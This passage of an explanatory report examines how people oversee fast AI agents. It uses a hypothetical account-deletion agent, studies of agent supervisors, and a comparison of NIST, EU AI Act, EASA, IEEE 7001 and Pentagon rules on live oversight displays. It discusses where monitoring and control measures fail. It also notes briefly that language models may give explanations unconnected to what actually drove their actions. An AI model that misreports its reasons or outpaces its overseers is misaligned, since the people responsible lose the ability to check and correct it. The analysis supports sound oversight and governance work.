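| At a risky step | A warning that the next batch has 70% confidence and affects shared folders | She can still stop it |
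| On demand | The evidence for any one account | She won't need it for most accounts |
| Afterwards | Complaints, wrongful deletions and the reasons for them | They help her set up the next job |

If the agent changes its method during the night, the briefing is out of date, and the engineer should get a warning about the change. This addresses Endsley's objection to relying on briefings without making the engineer reread everything at ten to two. Miller's objection to real-time displays is still serious if the warnings come every minute.

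### Overseeing agents that work faster than people read

The deletion agent processes 200 accounts a minute. If the engineer needs ten seconds to check an account, she can check six a minute, or 3% of them. A better layout might double that, but 94% would still go unchecked. Mitchell and colleagues describe this general problem in their 2026 paper on language-model agents. Agents produce plans, commands, reasoning and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and the relevant details are scattered among several tools and helper agents. The user also has to judge whether each step is accurate and safe while pursuing her own goal.

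Before testing a side panel for people waiting on agents, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten of them often watched an agent at work to catch its mistakes. This sometimes worked, as when one person stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But the interviewees mostly described the agents' running logs as illegible. One said, "I don't know what it's doing," and another often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

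Eleven of the 12 people interviewed also switched to other work during a run, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They found it hard to plan around a run because an agent might finish in seconds or take an hour. Pilots and control room operators have usually accepted that watching is their job, but these people had given a task to an agent so that they could stop thinking about it. A display designed for someone who monitors full-time may suit them badly.

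More detail does not necessarily help. Pu and colleagues cite work by Fernandes and colleagues in which long reasoning traces could make people perform worse and leave them unable to judge their own performance. In the test of the side panel, suggestions worked best when they concerned what the agent was currently doing. Suggestions that came too often or concerned steps too far ahead added to the mental load. The interviewees had similarly asked for a few suggestions that were close to their current work and that they could ignore.

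An engineer who supervises several agents loses time switching between them. Suppose each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of her attention. In theory she can keep five agents busy, because each needs her for a fifth of its 15-minute cycle. If she also needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each agent takes five minutes of a 17-minute cycle, so she can handle only three. Their requests take up 15 of every 17 minutes, which leaves her two minutes to notice an agent that has gone wrong without asking for help. When requests arrive together, some agents also have to wait.

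People under this pressure take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that routine approvals encourage quick, automatic judgements, and that people don't easily switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task. They also cite developers who felt "cognitively distant from the code they must review", and studies in which people's skills faded as they relied more on automation. If skills do fade, an overseer may understand the same report less well after a year than in her first week. Most of the experiments in this section were too short to detect that.

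Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at important points, displays that help people catch up after an absence, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating overseers before their attention fails. These sensible ideas come from research on automation and human-computer interaction, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test the measures with agents. Employers could also limit how many agents one person oversees. If the work can wait, the software could hold an agent at a safe point until the engineer has time to read its report, and it should include that waiting time in the cost of running the agent.

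## Which items laws and standards require

Whether the engineer gets any of this information depends partly on what the rules require the agent's supplier to provide. Five official texts cover parts of Endsley's list. The EU's AI Act binds companies that supply or use AI in Europe, and Directive 3000.09 binds the US Defense Department. NIST's framework and the engineering standard IEEE 7001 are voluntary. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on the evidence it expects to ask companies for.

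In the table, "before" means documents or training supplied before the work starts, and "live" means information available while the system runs. For the voluntary texts, "required" means the text calls for the item in full. The IEEE column counts an item if any of the standard's levels for users covers it.

| Item | NIST framework | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | EASA guidance | IEEE 7001 | Directive 3000.09 |
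|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptions | Absent | Partly, before | Partly, live | Absent | Absent |
| Interpretation | Partly, before | Partly, before and live | Partly, live | Absent | Absent |
| Projections | Absent | Absent | Partly, built in but not necessarily shown | Absent | Absent |
| Confidence | Partly, before | Partly, before | Required, live | Absent | Absent |
| State or mode | Absent | Partly, live | Partly, live | Absent | Required, live |
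| Ability in the present context | Partly, before | Partly, before | Required, live | Partly, before | Partly, before |
| Task status and performance | Partly, live | Partly, live | Partly, live | Partly, live | Partly, live |
| Projected actions and impact on others | Partly, before | Partly, before | Partly, live | Partly, live | Partly, before |
| Sufficiency of the situational representation | Absent | Absent | Partly, live | Absent | Absent |

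Only three of the 45 entries are "required", and of those, only the Directive 3000.09 entry comes from a binding text. Many of the "partly" entries depend on a generous reading, because the texts mostly describe what people should be able to do and let the designer decide what the screen shows.

### What NIST did with the comment

NIST published the final AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months after Endsley wrote, and it does not include her list. The framework says that transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why. All three concern the past, while most of Endsley's items concern the present or future.

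The framework's recommendations are for organisations. One is to document the system's "knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee its output. Another is to monitor the system's behaviour in production. A company could follow both with a good manual and a monthly review, even if the system showed nothing to the engineer overseeing it while it ran.

Some of the final text resembles other parts of Endsley's comment. She wanted robustness to include handling the wide variety of situations a system will meet, and the final definition refers to performance "under a variety of circumstances". But NIST took that definition from an international standard. In an appendix on human-AI interaction, NIST also calls for clearly defined human roles and acknowledges that presenting information about AI to people is complex. Many others commented on the draft, so the resemblance isn't evidence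 that NIST was responding to her.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI. One of the twelve risks it lists is "human-AI configuration," which includes automation bias and over-reliance, the problem Endsley was worried about. The profile does not list what a running system should report.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Both articles apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Most of these duties were meant to start in August 2026. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those used in education or the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

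Article 13 is mainly about documents. The supplier must provide instructions for use that describe the system's "capabilities and limitations of performance", including its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. If the deletion agent were a high-risk system, its instructions might include an accuracy of 97% and a warning that blank login dates lower it, but they would not have to show that many of the next 2,100 accounts lack login dates. The supplier must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which might not include the loss of customers' holiday photographs.

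Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to "duly monitor its operation", interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Monitoring requires some information about the system's state and progress, so the article implies a live display of some kind, but it doesn't specify one. A supplier could argue that a scrolling log is enough, although users of coding agents have described such logs as illegible. Technical standards written under the Act may settle the matter, but until they do, inspectors have few criteria for judging a display.

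### EASA and the system's own picture

EASA has gone furthest in turning items on the list into engineering objectives. The latest finished version of its concept paper on machine learning is Issue 02, from March 2024. On 3 June, EASA published a draft of Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds guidance for "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. A separate proposal from November 2025 would turn the general approach into detailed specifications that match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), a second proposal would apply those specifications to particular fields of aviation.

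Issue 02 sorts systems by how much they do. Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2A systems carry out predefined tasks and give feedback. A level 2B system, such as a virtual co-pilot, works with a person towards a shared goal and can renegotiate who does what. An EASA objective for level 2B is that the system should "build its own individual situation representation", which EASA describes as the machine equivalent of situation awareness.

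That objective is too vague to test by itself, but a tester could adapt SAGAT, the freeze-and-ask method for pilots, and compare the system's stored picture with the true state of a flight simulator. She could check whether the system has the other aircraft in the right place and correctly predicts when it will reach 500 feet. To test sufficiency, she would first list the facts the task depends on. If a landing depends on twelve facts, including whether the runway is wet, and the system has no entry for that one, it would fail even if the other eleven were accurate in every trial.

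Issue 02 makes the system's limits testable by using its operational design domain, the declared set of conditions in which it must work. The system should check that its inputs stay inside this domain in both "range and distribution". For example, a landing assistant meant for crosswinds of up to 25 knots and visibility above 800 metres must raise a flag at 30 knots. It should arguably also raise one in a 24-knot wind with visibility of 900 metres, because strong wind and fog seldom occur together and the training data may contain almost no such landings. Two further objectives, which can also be judged pass or fail, are that crews learn about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act and that their training covers what to do when they get such a warning.

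The system should also indicate its confidence in its output, "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty", and check that this confidence stays at the specified level. A percentage that a language model generates as text would probably not meet that wording unless someone had measured how accurate such percentages are.

EASA accepts part of Miller's case on timing and part of Endsley's. Training before the flight gives crews what EASA calls "latent explainability", which they use to work out the system's reasons for themselves. The system should tell the crew before it takes an action that will affect the flight, such as lowering the wheels. In an emergency, the explanation can wait until afterwards.

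Two parts of EASA's guidance are weaker. One objective is that explanations should be valid, but unlike most neighbouring objectives, it has no suggested way to comply. It may also be the hardest of the set to satisfy, because language models often leave out what drove their answers. EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, but under the automation conundrum, these users are the least likely to notice a failure.

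### IEEE 7001's levels

IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 separately for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can score 4 for investigators and 1 for users. Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, and his colleagues described the levels in a 2021 paper on the draft standard.

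| Level | What the user gets | A check on the deletion agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example situations | Does it cover a typical deletion job? |
| 2 | Interactive training | Can the engineer rehearse a job? |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest action, on request | Ask why it deleted the last account |
| 4 | An answer about what it would do in a given situation | Ask what it would do with a customer who pays but never logs in |
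| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs | Does it change when the next batch is riskier? |

Each level describes a property that a system either has or lacks, so two assessors should usually agree. The standard doesn't specify which level a system needs, but a buyer can write "level 4 for users" into a contract to give the supplier a definite requirement.

But the levels mostly cover when and how the user gets an explanation, and very little of what it must contain, which is why so many entries in the IEEE column are "absent". A language-model agent could also reach levels 3 and 4 with almost no effort, because it will answer any question, including questions about reasons it has no access to. The standard's drafters had robots in mind as well as software, and giving a robot a button that produces an explanation takes substantial engineering. For a chatbot, the assessor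 would have to check the answers against what the agent does on a copy of the data. Level 5 is also not necessarily best for a busy user.

### Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. Above all, it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them "feedback on system status", and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must cover the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions.

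The directive limits a weapon's future actions. The weapon must complete an engagement within a time frame and an area consistent with the operator's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. An equivalent rule would require the deletion agent to stop and ask if the job runs past 4:30 or the list grows beyond 38,000 accounts. Such a rule protects people even when nobody is reading the screen, but only against the deviations that someone thought to prohibit.

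### The items that rules seldom cover

Sufficiency and the system's projections of the world each appear in only one of the five texts. Sufficiency is hard to regulate because a system often cannot detect what it lacks. EASA partly addresses this by requiring the developer to declare the relevant conditions in advance, but this covers only foreseen gaps.

Laws and standards cover an AI system's reasons more widely than most of the items Endsley listed, even though she left reasons out. The AI Act, the NIST framework, IEEE 7001 and EASA's guidance all address explanations in some form. This may be because "explainable AI" was a popular research subject while officials were drafting these texts, and display transparency was a specialist one.

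### Do the texts reach language-model agents?

The NIST framework and IEEE 7001 are broad enough to cover agents, but both are voluntary. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons and excludes cyberspace capabilities. EASA's guidance applies only to aviation.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. Articles 13 and 14 probably would not apply to an agent that deletes old customer accounts, but they probably would if the company used the same agent to rank job applicants, because employment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

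A supplier of a general-purpose agent may not know which of these its customers will use it for. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 treat such a system as high-risk unless the supplier explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer in the terms is not enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. The original supplier must then cooperate, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly stated that nobody should adapt the system in this way.

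Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice are presumed to comply with these duties. The code includes testing models with tools attached and assessing the risk of losing control of the models. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, model developers can't fully foresee risks that arise only in a particular agent with particular tools. The results of the tests and assessments may help a regulator or the company that builds the agent, but they don't add anything to what the overseer sees on screen.

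### Can oversight duties work at the speed of agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, while an agent can plan, adapt and pick up new tools during a task. Evidence on overloaded overseers supports their doubts. At 200 accounts a minute, nobody could fulfil a duty to understand each decision, and the engineer might be blamed for decisions she never had time to see.

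Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, but it does not require a person to review every action. The Act also slows some decisions down. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, it generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. For defences against fast attacks, the Pentagon's directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that a person can stop before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", so whether a weapon meets the definition depends on how quickly harm builds up.

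Aviation may go further and give some of the monitoring to another machine. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unofficial essay on the draft of Issue 03, describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system imitates a watchful human and is meant to satisfy Article 14. That would solve the problem of speed, but it is unclear whether it would still be oversight by "natural persons", Article 14's term. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and tells regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

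Much of this disagreement arises because people have different duties in mind. Suppose the engineer needs 30 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press stop. The agent deletes 100 more accounts in that time, so the stop button alone is a poor safeguard. With the 30-day holding area, she could take all night and still recover every account. Article 14 also says that overseers must be able, where appropriate, to "reverse the output" of a system. If courts applied those words to an agent's actions as well as its recommendations, a supplier would have trouble defending a design that makes deletions permanent immediately. That reading would help customers more than a faster display would, but no court has yet had the chance to adopt it.
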